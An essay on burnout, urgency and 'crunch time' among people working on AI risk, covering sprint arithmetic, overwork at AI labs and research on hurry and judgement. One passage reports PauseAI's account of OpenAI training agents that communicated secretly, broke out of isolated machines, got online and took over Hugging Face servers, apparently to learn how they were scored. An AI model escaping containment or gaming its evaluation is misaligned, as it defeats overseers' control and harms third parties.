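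Salamon also opposed giving up or postponing romance or children because of AI, and said this was probably the hardest of her opinions to justify. She worried that when people set aside their deepest personal goals, it "messes up their access to caring and consciousness in general". If so, someone who gives up having a family to work harder on AI may end up caring less about AI too.

Her main evidence is her own life. Around 2016 she really wanted to try for a child, but she thought that short timelines and her usefulness meant she probably shouldn't. She examined her feelings with every technique she knew and asked the people around her who seemed to have insight. Most of them thought she was fine, both then and a few years later. But she slid into "a sort of bleached out depression" and found it hard to care about anything. She couldn't easily see the cause at the time, but now attributes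 the depression partly to that decision. This is one case, and she had other reasons to be unhappy, but it suggests that feeling at peace with such a decision doesn't show that it is harmless.

Another reader found it odd that the discussion treated children mainly as a goal of their parents. Someone who expects a catastrophe within eight years and can't prevent it might also ask whether having a child is fair to the child. Salamon's argument doesn't settle that, since it concerns how giving up a deep goal affects the person who does so.

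### Sixty hours or thirty-five

In the comments on Salamon's post, Buck Shlegeris, who helps run the AI safety group Redwood Research, made a case for accepting more burnout, though he said he was very unsure of it. He thought a reasonable number of people would be good enough to hire if they could work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they worked only 35. He thought it might be best for such a person to try 60 hours, even if they burned out and gave up on alignment for good. This seemed especially plausible to him if many more people would want to do the work later, making an hour of work now worth much more than an hour in a few years.

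Salamon conceded part of this. She agreed that 60 focused hours a week would probably produce more than 35 if one engineering project were all that mattered for AI safety and a person could contribute for only a year or two. At one point she extended this to about five years, though she still thought people would need holidays and days of rest to avoid working hard on pointless tasks.

She didn't think that was the actual situation. No single project made up most of AI safety, and the existing ones were partly short of managers, so someone just above the hiring line would add only a little more than the next candidate and could be useful elsewhere. The work was confusing too, and she thought people who averaged 35 hours a week were more likely than those who averaged 60 to notice that a project had stopped making sense. She also doubted that work would lose its value so quickly. In 2009 she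 had told herself that she needed to work hard for only five years, maybe ten, because by then she would be a negligible part of the field, but thirteen years later she still wasn't.

Their disagreement partly comes down to arithmetic. Suppose someone produces 10 units in one year at 60 hours a week and then burns out permanently, or could produce 4 units a year elsewhere at 35 hours:

| Period | Burn out after a year | Steady work, no loss of value | Steady work, value halves each year |
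|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 years | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 years | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| 10 years | 10 | 40 | 8 |

Steady work is better once the period is longer than two and a half years if work keeps its value, but it never catches up if that value halves each year. The table understates Shlegeris's case because not everyone who works 60 hours burns out, but it also overstates it because the 10 units include whatever the next candidate would have done.

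Both also left out working weeks between 35 and 60 hours. If fatigue reduced output as much as Pencavel found it did in munition workers, a 60-hour week would yield 59% more than a 35-hour week, but only 13% more than a 49-hour week. People also needn't risk burnout to find out whether they can sustain 60 hours. One commenter suggested trying several jobs and teams instead, and noticing which parts of the work were energising.

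Shlegeris agreed with "a bunch" of Salamon's reply. Pace added that the burnout he knew of came from bad working conditions, such as high expectations with little power or support, or from empty promises of community. Salamon had heard people excuse bad conditions by saying that AI was an emergency and managers had no time to fix them. An organisation that makes this excuse may lose people who could have coped with the hours.

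Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, loved the post but objected to treating AI and daily life as separate worlds. Parents who want their children to grow up have an ordinary, personal reason to reduce the risk from AI, just as they have one to save for college. He also thought many people needed to be told nearly the opposite, that they ask too little of themselves, are not fragile, and could do good work on AI without giving up a full life.

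Salamon agreed that many people underestimate what they can do and too rarely try hard or scary things, but thought these were often the same people who burn themselves out. She also doubted that everyone working on AI safety really expected their plans to help. She thought some only believed that they *ought* to believe it, often because it suited an organisation or their own position in it. Bensinger said her story had moved him towards her view on children, and he wondered whether he or people he knew were making a similar mistake.

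### Fear and the appeal of emergencies

The community Salamon was writing for had recently argued about what had made some of its members ill. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Jessica Taylor (2021) described a psychotic break she had in 2017, the year she left her research job at MIRI. It involved psychedelic drugs, and she said at least three other people in the same social circle had gone into psychiatric hospitals. According to Taylor, MIRI became very secretive as its leaders' timelines shortened, and she came to feel that solving alignment was uniquely her job. But she said MIRI had put little time pressure on her and she wasn't sorry she had worked there. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied that the illnesses had more to do with a circle of critics outside both organisations. He later added that the man at the centre of that circle disputed this, and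 that they were still trying to work out what had happened. In *Occupational Infohazards*, published that December, Taylor rejected Alexander's explanation and blamed many influences, including secrecy and her belief that she could easily cause immense harm in her job. We can't tell from these accounts how much urgency contributed, and long hours play little part in any of them.

Salamon makes a more modest claim about CFAR itself in *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (September 2025), where she says she thinks fear and urgency helped create "tricky dynamics" there. She now wants working at CFAR to leave staff no worse off in the short or long run, and doesn't want them to make large sacrifices for a distant benefit that nobody can check.

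People may also overestimate how many emergencies there are. In a passage she moved from the post to the comments, Salamon argues that messages about emergencies spread partly because they include calls to act at once and tell others. People reason worse when rushed, so they may pass on a bad argument before thinking it through. She recommends treating a call for urgent action a bit like a request for money. She adds that any particular emergency may still be real, and people still have to look at the evidence.

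When Pace later reviewed the post, he noticed that he was drawn to emergencies, where "all the moves are forced moves". If there is a fire, he can put it out without feeling awkward or uncertain, and he doesn't have to take responsibility for anything else. With AI, though, nobody can be sure what dealing with the emergency would involve. People who feel that their moves are forced may stop asking whether they picked the right task.

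In *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help*, a campaigner describes committing to a strategy that would take three to six years, with some benefits along the way. Because of this, people who panicked about three-year timelines accused the campaigner of not taking the danger seriously. They preferred to hope that a tweet or video would go viral, which they could attempt alone within days. The campaigner may be biased toward their own strategy, but a plan can easily seem better than it is just because someone can start it right away.

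### Both tests in December 2026

People who accept the shortest recent forecasts expect the dangerous period to last one to three years, much less than the thirty Salamon allowed for. Her advice about sleep and exercise still clearly holds, because even one year is far too long to skimp on either.

Her advice about building new abilities is less useful for someone planning only one to three years ahead. She was excited about people becoming scientists or writers and gave points for making films or founding cities, but few people who start now will have much to show for it by 2029. It makes more sense to keep the abilities one has and add only those that are quick to learn. For example, someone could get useful practice at working in a group by organising a public meeting next month.

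The end date is also easy to get wrong. *Consider chilling out in 2028* predicts that in 2028 people will say timelines are a little longer than they thought, but AGI is still just around the corner. A friend of its author compared this to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever without getting any higher. Salamon's working life fits that description, but most recent forecasts have erred in the other direction. Either way, somebody who treats each of the next three years as the last will use up three years' worth of reserves, so they should ask today whether they could make the same decision again next December and the December after that.

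It is harder to judge whether people have better maps than in 2022. Some tasks are clearer, such as the projects METR lacks the staff for. But an engineer on one of those projects may know exactly how to finish it and still be unsure how much it will reduce the risk, whereas the homeowner knows both how to earn the money and that paying the mortgage will save the home.

Clear tasks have another drawback in 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) explains that METR measures a software task's difficulty by how long it would take a human expert. AI systems can finish longer and longer tasks by this measure. Someone who gives up their general abilities for one well-defined programming task could find an AI system doing it by the summer. They would then need the abilities they had given up, such as judging which programming tasks are worth doing.

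Salamon's concession about 60-hour weeks therefore applies to some people now. An engineer on a good team who has to finish a test before a company releases its next model has a clear task and a short deadline. If they are also hard to replace, they have a good case for working 60-hour weeks until the test is done. The pharmacist doesn't yet have a task like that, and would probably gain more from working out which task to take on. In the table above, burning out after a year is better than steady work if the period lasts one year, but worse if it lasts three and work keeps its value. So even people who agree on "one to three years" can't tell from that alone which is better for them.

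Shorter timelines make postponing a child look like a smaller sacrifice. A thirty-year-old who waits until 2029 may lose little, but a forty-year-old may lose the chance to have one. Ten years ago, though, Salamon also thought she had good reason to wait. Anyone who decides to wait now should at least agree with their partner on a date to reconsider, and keep to it even if forecasters then expect only one more year.

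## Saving the greatest effort for a final period, and the strain of 2026

Someone who can't go all out for years could still save one such effort for the period when it matters most. Eli Tyre wrote about preparing for that period in *How do we prepare for final crunch time?*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong. He started from a claim he had heard from others, that most of the useful work on AI alignment will happen in the last few years or even months before transformative AI. Until then, nobody knows quite what the dangerous systems will be like. Near the end, researchers will be able to quickly test their ideas on systems much like the ones that matter.

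If this is right, people who worked on alignment in 2021 were mostly preparing for later work, their own or someone else's. Tyre asked what would best equip the people doing that later work.

### Preparing for the last stretch

One of his suggestions is to work out in advance what will be worth paying for in that period but isn't now. Suppose a cook and a cleaner would cost a researcher $2,000 a month and free 50 hours, which comes to $40 an hour. If an hour of the researcher's work does as much good as a $20 donation, they should do the cooking and cleaning themselves and donate the money. If an hour near the end does four times as much good, it is worth $80 and they should hire the help. The same reasoning applies to using up personal reserves. The extra work gained from a month of bad sleep might be too little to justify it today but enough in the final month.

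Tyre also suggests practising with short periods of working without holding anything back. Someone who has never done this doesn't know whether their sleep, their temper or their judgement will fail first, and they can find out in an ordinary fortnight, when little is at stake. But they can't learn from a fortnight whether they would last six months. In Britain's munition factories, the men boring shells worked much longer hours for three weeks with little loss of hourly output, but nobody knows how they would have done in the sixth month.

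He also suggests finding one's best pattern of rest while there is still time to experiment. Some people may do best with a full day off every week, others with a long walk every afternoon, and it could take months to find out. This seems the safest part of the proposal, since good rest is useful even if the final stretch never comes.

Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement site ClearerThinking, told Rodriguez (2026) in an interview for 80,000 Hours that "boom and bust" is a bad strategy. He was describing a pattern in which people get frightened, push very hard, burn out and have to stop. He thinks fear prepares people for short bursts of drastic action but harms them if it lasts for months. He compares people working on huge risks to Olympic athletes, who need real rest and varied training even if all they care about is winning.

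The comparison also supports Tyre, because athletes do go all out in the final. However, they know the date of the Olympics years in advance.

Late work may not be worth more, either. A treaty can take years to negotiate, and someone who waits for the last six months may find that governments have already decided. That person also needs to be in the right job by then. AI systems may be doing most of the research by that point. An hour of human work could then be worth much more if one researcher directs fifty AI agents, or much less if the agents hardly need directing. A tired researcher with fifty agents would also pass each mistake on to all of them.

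### Claims that it has begun

Tyre describes crunch time as depending on when it ends, so nobody can be sure it has started until it is over, though people have announced that it has.

In early 2025, someone on a forum for effective altruists wrote that there was a good chance the final period was starting. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had recently said they expected AGI within three years. OpenAI had found that its models gave better answers when given longer to work them out, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had copied the method at much lower cost. OpenAI and its partners also planned to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. The writer advised people to give much less weight to any plan that needed several years, and instead to campaign in public, build contacts in the Trump administration, or get a job at a leading AI company, where they would have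 access to the most advanced models. One commenter replied that researchers inside the companies were mostly worse placed to do research than those outside.

A year later Ajeya Cotra, who now assesses risks at METR, used the phrase "crunch time" in an interview with 80,000 Hours. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*, she meant a possibly short window in which AI can greatly speed up AI research but isn't yet beyond human control. She wanted AI companies to be more open, and early warning systems so that nobody could build superintelligence in secret. She advised individuals to use AI as much as possible in almost any job, partly to know what it can do and partly because they won't keep up without it.

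Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, said that crunch time was "arguably here now" when he reposted the interview that spring. Cotra's forecasts for 2026 had started to come true in the year's first couple of months, and Anthropic's new Mythos model had reportedly found unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. He told listeners that if they had been waiting for AI to get serious, it was time to get involved.

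Cotra's definition has the advantage that people can check it without knowing the future. The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred in November might well count as the start, though people could argue about whether 1.7 is enough.

The most dramatic announcement came in August, in PauseAI's *Into the endgame* (2026), a personal message from the campaign group's head. In May, OpenAI had started training new AI agents on machines that were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet. The agents found a way to communicate through a message board, broke through OpenAI's defences and got online on 26 May. Staff noticed only on 4 July, when the activity crashed an internal system. They fixed the flaws the agents had used and resumed training two days later. By 16 July the agents had found new flaws, got online again and taken over the servers of Hugging Face, a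 company that hosts AI models, in under 13 hours.

From this, PauseAI concludes that the next generation of AI will probably lead to a large catastrophe or a loss of control. It tells people at the AI companies to take a holiday and think, then to quit and blow the whistle. It tells experimental alignment researchers to quit as well, arguing that their work makes the companies look safe and speeds up AI. It asks everyone else to join PauseAI, write to their representatives and hand out flyers.

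The break-ins are strong evidence that AI agents can do serious damage and that OpenAI didn't have them under control. They are weaker evidence about when the point of no return will come. METR, which investigated in August, thought the agents' main motive was to learn how the evaluation was scored. That is alarming, but we can't tell from it whether we have six months or three years.

These calls to action also conflict, since the forum writer wanted people to join the AI companies and PauseAI wants them to leave. If PauseAI is right, someone who followed the forum writer's advice and sprinted at a company for six months would have exhausted themselves making things worse. They would also have finished by the autumn of 2025, before Cotra gave her interview. A listener who started a six-month sprint when Labenz told them to would have run out of energy around October 2026, just before the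 most alarming forecasts came out.

### Six months to spend

Suppose someone normally produces 1 unit of work a month. They can sprint for six months, producing 1.5 units a month, but then produce only 0.5 a month for the next six months while they recover. The point of no return is 18 months away, and work in the last six months before it counts four times as much as earlier work.

| Start of the sprint | Total value over 18 months |
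|---|---|
| Never | 36 |
| A year too early | 36 |
| Six months too early | 27 |
| Three months too early | 37.5 |
| On time | 48 |
| Three months too late | 42 |

Sprinting increases a person's total work here only if the deadline arrives before they have to recover. Otherwise they lose as much work while recovering as they gained, so the sprint helps only if it moves work into the months when it counts for more. Someone who starts late misses part of that benefit, but someone who starts six months early does worse than if they had never sprinted, because they spend the most important months recovering.

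Starting a year early does no harm as long as the person recovers in six months. If they are still at half strength at the end, their total is 24.

The table is too favorable to latecomers in one way, because it assumes work counts right up to the last day. If the work takes three months to have an effect, as a briefing for legislators might, someone who starts three months late gains nothing by sprinting.

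Now suppose this person hears that the last six months have begun. They think that if this is wrong, the last six months will begin half a year from now. Sprinting at once gains them 12 units if the claim is right. If it is wrong, they end up 21 units behind where they would have been if they had waited and sprinted on time. So they should start only if they think the claim has at least a

21 ÷ (21 + 12) ≈ 64%

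chance of being right. But perhaps they wouldn't recognise the real start when it came. Then the alternative to sprinting now is never sprinting at all, a false alarm costs them only 9 units, and 43% is enough.

It helps to decide in advance what would mark the start of the final period, preferably with a colleague who will say so if nothing has happened. A researcher might choose a particular speed-up in METR's estimates or a particular decision by their own government. They should check these signs often, because even a good forecaster's predictions can become outdated within weeks. Cotra came third out of more than 400 people in a survey of forecasts for 2025, but on 5 March 2026 she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the software forecasts she had made on 14 January already looked much too conservative.

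### Ninety-hour weeks and sick leave

Some people at AI companies are already sprinting, though not for the reason Tyre had in mind. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026) summarises interviews the BBC held with current and former staff in August 2026. They said big development pushes at OpenAI and Anthropic could last for weeks, with workweeks of more than 90 hours. One former OpenAI employee had worked at least 70 hours most weeks, and described crisis meetings, weekend work and "super cut-throat" performance reviews that could end in sudden layoffs. Neither company replied to the BBC.

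A 90-hour week is far longer than any in the munition records. It means working almost 13 hours a day with no day off, which leaves someone who sleeps eight hours a night about three hours a day for everything else. *AI Is Said to Boost Work Efficiency*, in The Asia Business Daily, reports that sprints sometimes lasted several weeks and that some employees worked more than 90 hours in a seven-day period, but this could mean that only their worst week was that long.

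The Wall Street Journal had already reported on similar hours in October 2025. PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams* quotes Josh Batson, an Anthropic scientist, as saying they were trying to "speedrun 20 years of scientific progress in two years".

The former OpenAI employee now works 50 to 60 hours a week at another AI startup, except during sprints before a release. There will always be another release, so someone who works like this has no final stretch to save effort for. Someone who planned to save six months of effort for the end could easily use it up on product launches.

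Lilian Weng, who cofounded the AI company Thinking Machines Lab after working at OpenAI, announced in July 2026 that she was stepping down because of prolonged stress and health problems. She didn't name an illness, but told colleagues that she had been ill more often in the past seven months than at any other time in her life. She no longer felt able to keep up the pace a startup needs. Business Insider covered her departure, and *AI竞赛背后，从业者健康成为新代价* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, summarizes it.

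The same article mentions two others who left full-time roles or moved into advisory ones this year, but their cases are harder to interpret. Fidji Simo of OpenAI has a chronic condition that causes palpitations, dizziness and fainting, and Greg Yang, a cofounder of xAI, has Lyme disease. Overwork may have made either illness harder to bear, but they might also have coped with the hours if they had been well.

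Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangers, is closer to what Tyre imagined, since its staff have the most to do just before a company releases a model. In September the Financial Times reported that several of them had taken mental-health leave or seen a professional counsellor. According to the Korean journalist 이 (2026), in *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가*, four people who spoke to the newspaper blamed the intense testing before each release and how quickly AI was spreading and improving.

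These reports show that some people under this pressure have become unwell. They can't show how common that is, because journalists mostly hear from people with complaints, and nobody compared the staff with similar people who work forty hours a week. Amin Shali, an engineer who left Google in May, told the BBC that his sleep and health had improved since. This offers a before-and-after comparison, but leaving freed him from both the night-time repairs and the pressure to use AI tools, so we can't tell which change helped.

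The causes are also mixed together. Testers at the institute had too much to do and were finding out frightening things. Staff at OpenAI worked long hours and could lose their jobs if a colleague looked better. The remedy depends on which of these did the damage. Hiring more testers would help with the workload, but a tester who is mainly afraid might go home earlier and spend the evening reading about AI. (Some people have also left AI companies on grounds of conscience, which is different again.)

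### What counts as burnout

Burnout has a more precise meaning in research than in most of these stories. The World Health Organization describes it as the result of chronic workplace stress that hasn't been successfully managed, and doesn't class it as a medical condition.

The best-known measure is the Maslach Burnout Inventory, which the psychologists Christina Maslach and Susan Jackson published in 1981. People rate how often statements about their work, such as feeling drained by it, are true of them, from 0 (never) to 6 (every day). Researchers score exhaustion, cynicism or distance from the job, and how effective people feel separately. Somebody can be exhausted and still believe in their work, which would be typical after a hard month. If they are also cynical and feel they achieve nothing, a free weekend is unlikely to be enough for them to recover.

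The scale has no agreed point at which burnout begins. *Prevalence of Burnout Among Physicians* (2018), a review of 182 studies by Rotenstein and colleagues, found at least 142 definitions of burnout, and estimates of the share of doctors with burnout ranged from 0 to 80.5%.

We should be careful with the only recent figures for people who work on AI risk. Greenberg's team surveyed people working on AI, animal welfare and similar causes, and about 60 to 110 people answered each question. He told 80,000 Hours in June that 59% reported some experience of burnout, which they could define for themselves. The answers about effects are more useful, with 52% of those who answered saying that psychological difficulties at least moderately hurt their effectiveness and 45% saying they had considered cutting back or leaving. Very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety disorder or depression. The most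 common complaint, reported by 68%, was that they couldn't switch off after work.

These numbers may be too high if people who are struggling were more eager to answer, but the survey also probably never reached those who burned out and left the field, which would make the numbers too low.

A forum commenter looked up similar figures for young academics to supply the missing comparison. In an international survey by the journal *Nature*, 51% of postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving because of mental-health concerns related to their work, slightly more than the 45% in Greenberg's survey. The commenter suspected that much of the strain in AI safety comes from ordinary causes such as long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers, and that people find it more flattering to blame the end of the world. Someone else replied that academics are badly paid and have little job security,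 so if people in a well-funded field feel just as bad, the subject itself may be hurting them. The first commenter answered that much of the work in AI safety consists of fellowships lasting a few months, after which people have to apply again.

I find the ordinary explanation more convincing for the trouble switching off, which is common in any demanding job.

Fear may matter more at the Security Institute, where people see what the newest models can do before anyone else. Longer hours can even come with less fear, since some people in Greenberg's survey said they felt less anxious once they had started doing something concrete.

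The institute could learn a lot by giving the Maslach questions to its testers, and to colleagues who aren't involved in the testing, before, during and after a release. Anyone who follows Tyre's advice and practises a sprint can do a small version of this by answering the same few questions every week, from a month before the sprint until their scores return to where they began. If that takes three months after a two-week sprint, they should plan a final effort much shorter than six months.

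## Elias Schmied's argument that trying hard distorts judgement

In June 2026 Elias Schmied argued in *a simple argument for trying less hard*, a post for effective altruists, that trying hard makes it more difficult for people to notice if their work is harmful. On his account, somebody could be healthy and productive and still do damage by trying hard. Most other warnings about overwork concern its effects on the worker, who gets less done or becomes ill and has to stop.

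The argument runs roughly like this:

1. People who try to improve the long-term future are very unsure of the sign of their impact.
2. They therefore need to judge carefully, to avoid doing harm in expectation.
3. Trying hard distorts judgement. It makes people more prone to motivated reasoning, which means believing something because they want it to be true, and it leaves them less room to reflect.

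Therefore, other things equal, they should try less hard.

Trying hard can mean working very long hours or being intensely goal-directed, so somebody could do it in a 40-hour week. Schmied doesn't say how much less people should try, and grants that the arguments for trying harder may outweigh this one.

Salamon's case for keeping reserves is similar, but she worries mainly that people will exhaust themselves on something useless. A harmful project is worse than a useless one because it hurts other people as well as wasting the time of those working on it.

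### Work that might do harm

Schmied lists eight ways in which work on AI safety could backfire, though he doubts several of them. One is that regulation could concentrate control of AI in a few hands, which could help somebody seize power, or spread it widely, which could help people misuse it. Somebody lobbying for a bill has to guess which danger is greater and how the bill would affect both. Another is that weak or misleading safety research could reassure people who ought to be worried.

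In the most infamous example, efforts to make AI safe contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Many people in AI safety now think these companies are building the technology too fast.

Schmied also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who thinks the odds that such work does good on balance are "worse than 51/49" but is still excited to do it. Karnofsky has heard many stories of people doing harm in small ways, such as by annoying the one person whose support turned out to matter, even though their research was great.

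Other kinds of charity have this problem too, but usually to a lesser degree. A group that hands out malaria nets can count malaria cases before and after. People working on the long-term future get no direct feedback about their effect on it. A short deadline doesn't help much, because somebody who lobbied for a law in 2026 and is still alive in 2030 won't know what would have happened without the law. They can get feedback on intermediate steps. For example, a campaigner can find out whether a leaflet changes readers' minds, but not whether that leads to a better law.

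Schmied finds it a little odd that people who focus on the long term tend to work more intensely than other effective altruists, even though they have more reason to be careful. They probably do so because they think more is at stake and time is short, which are the first two premises of the argument for all-out effort.

### Effort and direction

The earlier formula for a project that could do equal good or harm becomes a small model of Schmied's argument once it includes effort. If *e* is how much effort somebody makes and *r* the probability that they are pushing in the right direction, the expected benefit is

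*e* × (2*r* − 1).

Suppose somebody makes 50% more effort, and this lowers *r* by 5 percentage points. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

| | Normal effort | 50% more effort |
|---|---|---|
| Direction very uncertain | 1 × (2 × 0.60 − 1) = 0.20 | 1.5 × (2 × 0.55 − 1) = 0.15 |
| Direction fairly clear | 1 × (2 × 0.90 − 1) = 0.80 | 1.5 × (2 × 0.85 − 1) = 1.05 |

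The same loss of judgement makes the extra effort a mistake in the first case but leaves it well worth making in the second. In general, 50% more effort is worthwhile as long as *r* falls by less than (2*r* − 1)/6. That limit is about 13 percentage points for somebody who starts at 0.90, about 3 for somebody at 0.60, and a third of a point at Karnofsky's 0.51.

Fatigue makes the margins smaller. On Pencavel's curve for munition workers, going from 40 hours a week to 60 raises output by 39%, not 50%, so a drop of only 2.8 points cancels the gain for somebody who starts at 0.60.

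The result also depends on how much harm mistaken projects do. Many achieve nothing and harm nobody. If all of them were like that, the expected benefit would be *e* × *r*, and the extra effort in the first row would raise it from 0.60 to about 0.83. The extra effort in that row is a mistake only if a wrong push does at least 82% as much harm as a right push does good. That could be true of lobbying for a bad law, but it seems unlikely for most technical research that leads nowhere, unless it also gives people false confidence.

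So two people who work equally hard can have very different reasons to worry. An engineer fixing a known fault in a safety test probably has a fairly high *r*, at least if the test is a good idea. Someone deciding whether to support a bill that would give one agency control over all advanced AI should be much less sure that theirs is high.

### What hurry did to seminary students

The argument also works only if trying hard lowers *r*, and Schmied offers little evidence that it does. The central claim is that the harder people push toward a goal, the more they bend the evidence to justify it. In a footnote, Schmied calls this well known in psychology but cites no study, and mentions that the AI model Opus 4.8 wrote the sentence.

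Schmied adds a more speculative reason, based on a theory of the brain called active inference. In this theory, beliefs and desires are both expectations about the world, so wanting something strongly might change what a person perceives, and consciously trying to be objective might not fully correct for it. This could be true to some extent, but people can usually tell their desires from their beliefs, as when someone who badly wants lunch knows they haven't eaten it yet.

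The experiments closest to Schmied's argument put people in a hurry, offered them very large rewards or gave them a deadline. The best known is Darley and Batson's *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973). Forty students from Princeton Theological Seminary took part over three days in December 1970. Each walked alone to another building to record a short talk. An assistant told some that they were late, told others to go right over, and told the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed an accomplice of the experimenters slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned.

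Five of the eight students with time to spare helped in some way (63%). So did 10 of the 22 in the middle group (45%), but only one of the ten who thought they were late (10%).

The hurried students' later accounts are more relevant to Schmied's argument. Almost all of them said the man might have needed help, but many seem not to have realised this when they walked past him. Darley and Batson compare this to a narrowing of the mental map. Other students arrived looking anxious and seem to have decided not to stop, perhaps because the experimenter was relying on them to be on time. They had noticed the problem and were torn between two people who needed them, which isn't the same as distorted judgement.

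The groups were very small. If hurry made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between the most and least hurried groups would occur by chance about 4% of the time. If one more of the ten late students had stopped, that figure would have been about 14%.

Darley and Batson also famously concluded that thinking about the Good Samaritan, the Bible story of a man who stops to help an injured stranger, didn't make students more likely to help. Their data may not support this. About half the students were going to talk about the story, and the others about careers for seminary graduates. In the first group 53% helped, compared with 29% in the second. *Good Samaritans in experiments*, a critique of the study's statistics, points out that an experiment with 40 people could easily miss a real difference of this size. It accepts that hurry had the larger effect. If thinking about the story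 did increase helping, reminding busy people what their work is for might partly protect them from the effects of hurry.

There seems to be no direct replication, and related research is mixed. *Nonzero-Sum Time Perception Is Associated with Greater Willingness to Help* cites several studies suggesting that people who are short of time help less. *The effect of time pressure and ego depletion* describes the results for adults as contradictory, because time pressure made people more cooperative in some experiments and more selfish in others.

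Research on a related question shows how fragile such results can be. Several laboratories repeated a 2012 experiment by David Rand, in which people who had to decide quickly cooperated more than people who had to wait. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Project Examines Cooperation Under Time Pressure* reports that the effect appeared when researchers, like Rand, left out everyone who hadn't kept to the time limits, but that there was little or no effect when they counted everyone. People who manage to answer in time may differ from those who don't, so leaving out the second group can create a difference that time pressure didn't cause.

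These experiments differ greatly from a career decision. They measure generosity, and a generous person can still be wrong about AI policy. The seminary students were a few minutes late for a talk that mattered little to them, so they had little reason to deceive themselves. Somebody who has worked on an urgent project for two years has had plenty of time to think about what they neglected, but they may have spent that time working, and they now have a reputation to protect.

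### What large rewards did to performance

Effort can also fail because the person cares too much about the result. Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues (2009), in *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*, tested this in rural India, where they could afford to offer rewards that were large by local standards. They had 87 people play six games that needed creativity, concentration or physical skill, and randomly set each person's top reward per game at 4, 40 or 400 rupees. At the time, 400 rupees was about four-fifths of the average person's monthly spending there.

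People on low pay earned 35% of the maximum they could have won, those on medium pay earned 37%, and those on very high pay earned only 20%. To earn the full reward in one game, players had to fit nine metal quarter-circles into a frame within two minutes. A quarter of the low-pay group and a third of the medium-pay group managed it, but nobody in the very-high-pay group did. That group did worse overall, but the difference was statistically clear in only three of the six games.

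Ariely and colleagues repeated the test with 24 students at MIT, who could earn up to $30 or up to $300 for four minutes' work. With the larger reward they did worse at finding pairs of numbers that add up to ten, but better at pressing two keys in turn as fast as possible. In a third experiment, 39 people in Chicago solved an average of 1.16 out of three anagrams in private and 0.67 when the others were watching, although the pay was the same.

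These results suggest that pressure helps with simple physical effort but can harm thinking. The two larger experiments had different participants and tasks, so they support each other to some extent. However, raising the reward tenfold from low to medium did no clear harm, and most people working on AI safety presumably don't feel as if a month's income depends on the next two minutes. Someone who believes that thousands of lives depend on their work might feel something similar before an important meeting, but it is hard to imagine them feeling it every day for a year.

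The experiments also measured how well people did a task that somebody else had chosen. In the model, choking under pressure on such a task makes effort less productive but doesn't change *r*. Choking lowers *r* only if it worsens people's choice of what to work on. That is possible, since choosing a project takes thought and often creativity, but the experiments didn't test it.

### Chocolate and false urgency

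An experiment on deadlines comes closer, because its participants did choose what to work on. *The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu, Yang and Hsee, 2018) reports five experiments on whether people pick a worse task because it seems urgent. Press Herald describes one with 124 people, who could write a product review for three chocolates or another for five. Almost everyone chose five. The researchers gave another group a ten-minute deadline for the three-chocolate review and 24 hours for the other, and 31% of that group chose the three chocolates.

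Later experiments used money, with similar results. Wu (2024) describes one in *Navigating the Balance Between Urgency and Importance*. People chose between an "urgent" task that paid 12 cents and another that paid 16. They had plenty of time for either, so the deadline gave them no reason to take less money. People who felt busy in their daily lives were more likely to choose the urgent task, though busyness may not have been the cause.

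This seems to be the best evidence for a weaker version of Schmied's premise, that pressure draws attention away from what an action achieves. Checking whether one's work does harm is important but has no deadline, so it is easy to put off. Meng Zhu, who led the research, had noticed that she put off medical check-ups while she answered emails. She started to think harder about priorities after several close friends were diagnosed with late-stage cancer. Zhu also found that a distant deadline can make a task seem harder and make people more likely to give up on it, according to Medical Xpress (2018).

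But more than two-thirds of the people with a false deadline still chose the better reward, and the others got two fewer chocolates. People probably think harder about where to work for the next two years than about two chocolates. In AI safety, the urgent task may also be the important one, for instance when legislators vote next week.

Wu's own experiments found the opposite bias. Players, 483 of them in the second experiment alone, put tasks in order over several rounds, and each task had a deadline and a number of points. They gave too much weight to the points and too little to the deadlines, especially when the two conflicted. The games weren't a direct replication, because Zhu's participants chose only one task and had nothing to lose by ignoring the deadline, but they suggest that people don't always favour what is urgent. In Wu's first experiment, players who planned the whole order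 in advance did almost as well as possible, so somebody with a crowded week may do better by deciding on Sunday when to question their plans than by waiting for a quiet moment.

None of these experiments tests whether people who work harder on a cause become more biased about it. To test that, researchers could follow people on real projects through normal weeks and a sprint, show them new evidence about their project each time, some of it unfavourable, and compare their verdicts with those of outsiders. If the participants played down the unfavourable evidence more during the sprint, Schmied would have a much stronger case. If they played it down just as much in normal weeks, the bias might come from their salary, friends or pride, and working fewer hours wouldn't remove it.

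### Reflection is also effort

Readers of the post raised three objections. One reader pointed out that examining one's own plans is hard work too, so "trying less hard" may be the wrong advice, and suggested "rocketing in a particular pre-determined direction less hard" instead.

The model supports this. Suppose somebody whose *r* is 0.60 spends a tenth of their time checking their direction, and this raises *r* to 0.65. Their expected benefit rises from 0.20 to 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27, with no change in how hard they work. For somebody whose *r* goes from 0.90 to 0.95, it rises only from 0.80 to 0.81. Reflection is therefore most valuable to the people for whom extra effort is riskiest.

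Schmied was unhappy with the post's framing but had already partly answered it by saying that consciously trying to be objective may not have the same effect as trying less hard. A person who wants their project to succeed can spend Friday afternoons looking for its flaws and find only small ones. That is a real risk, but it isn't inevitable. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, for example, left the Manhattan Project in 1944, while it was still racing to build the atomic bomb.

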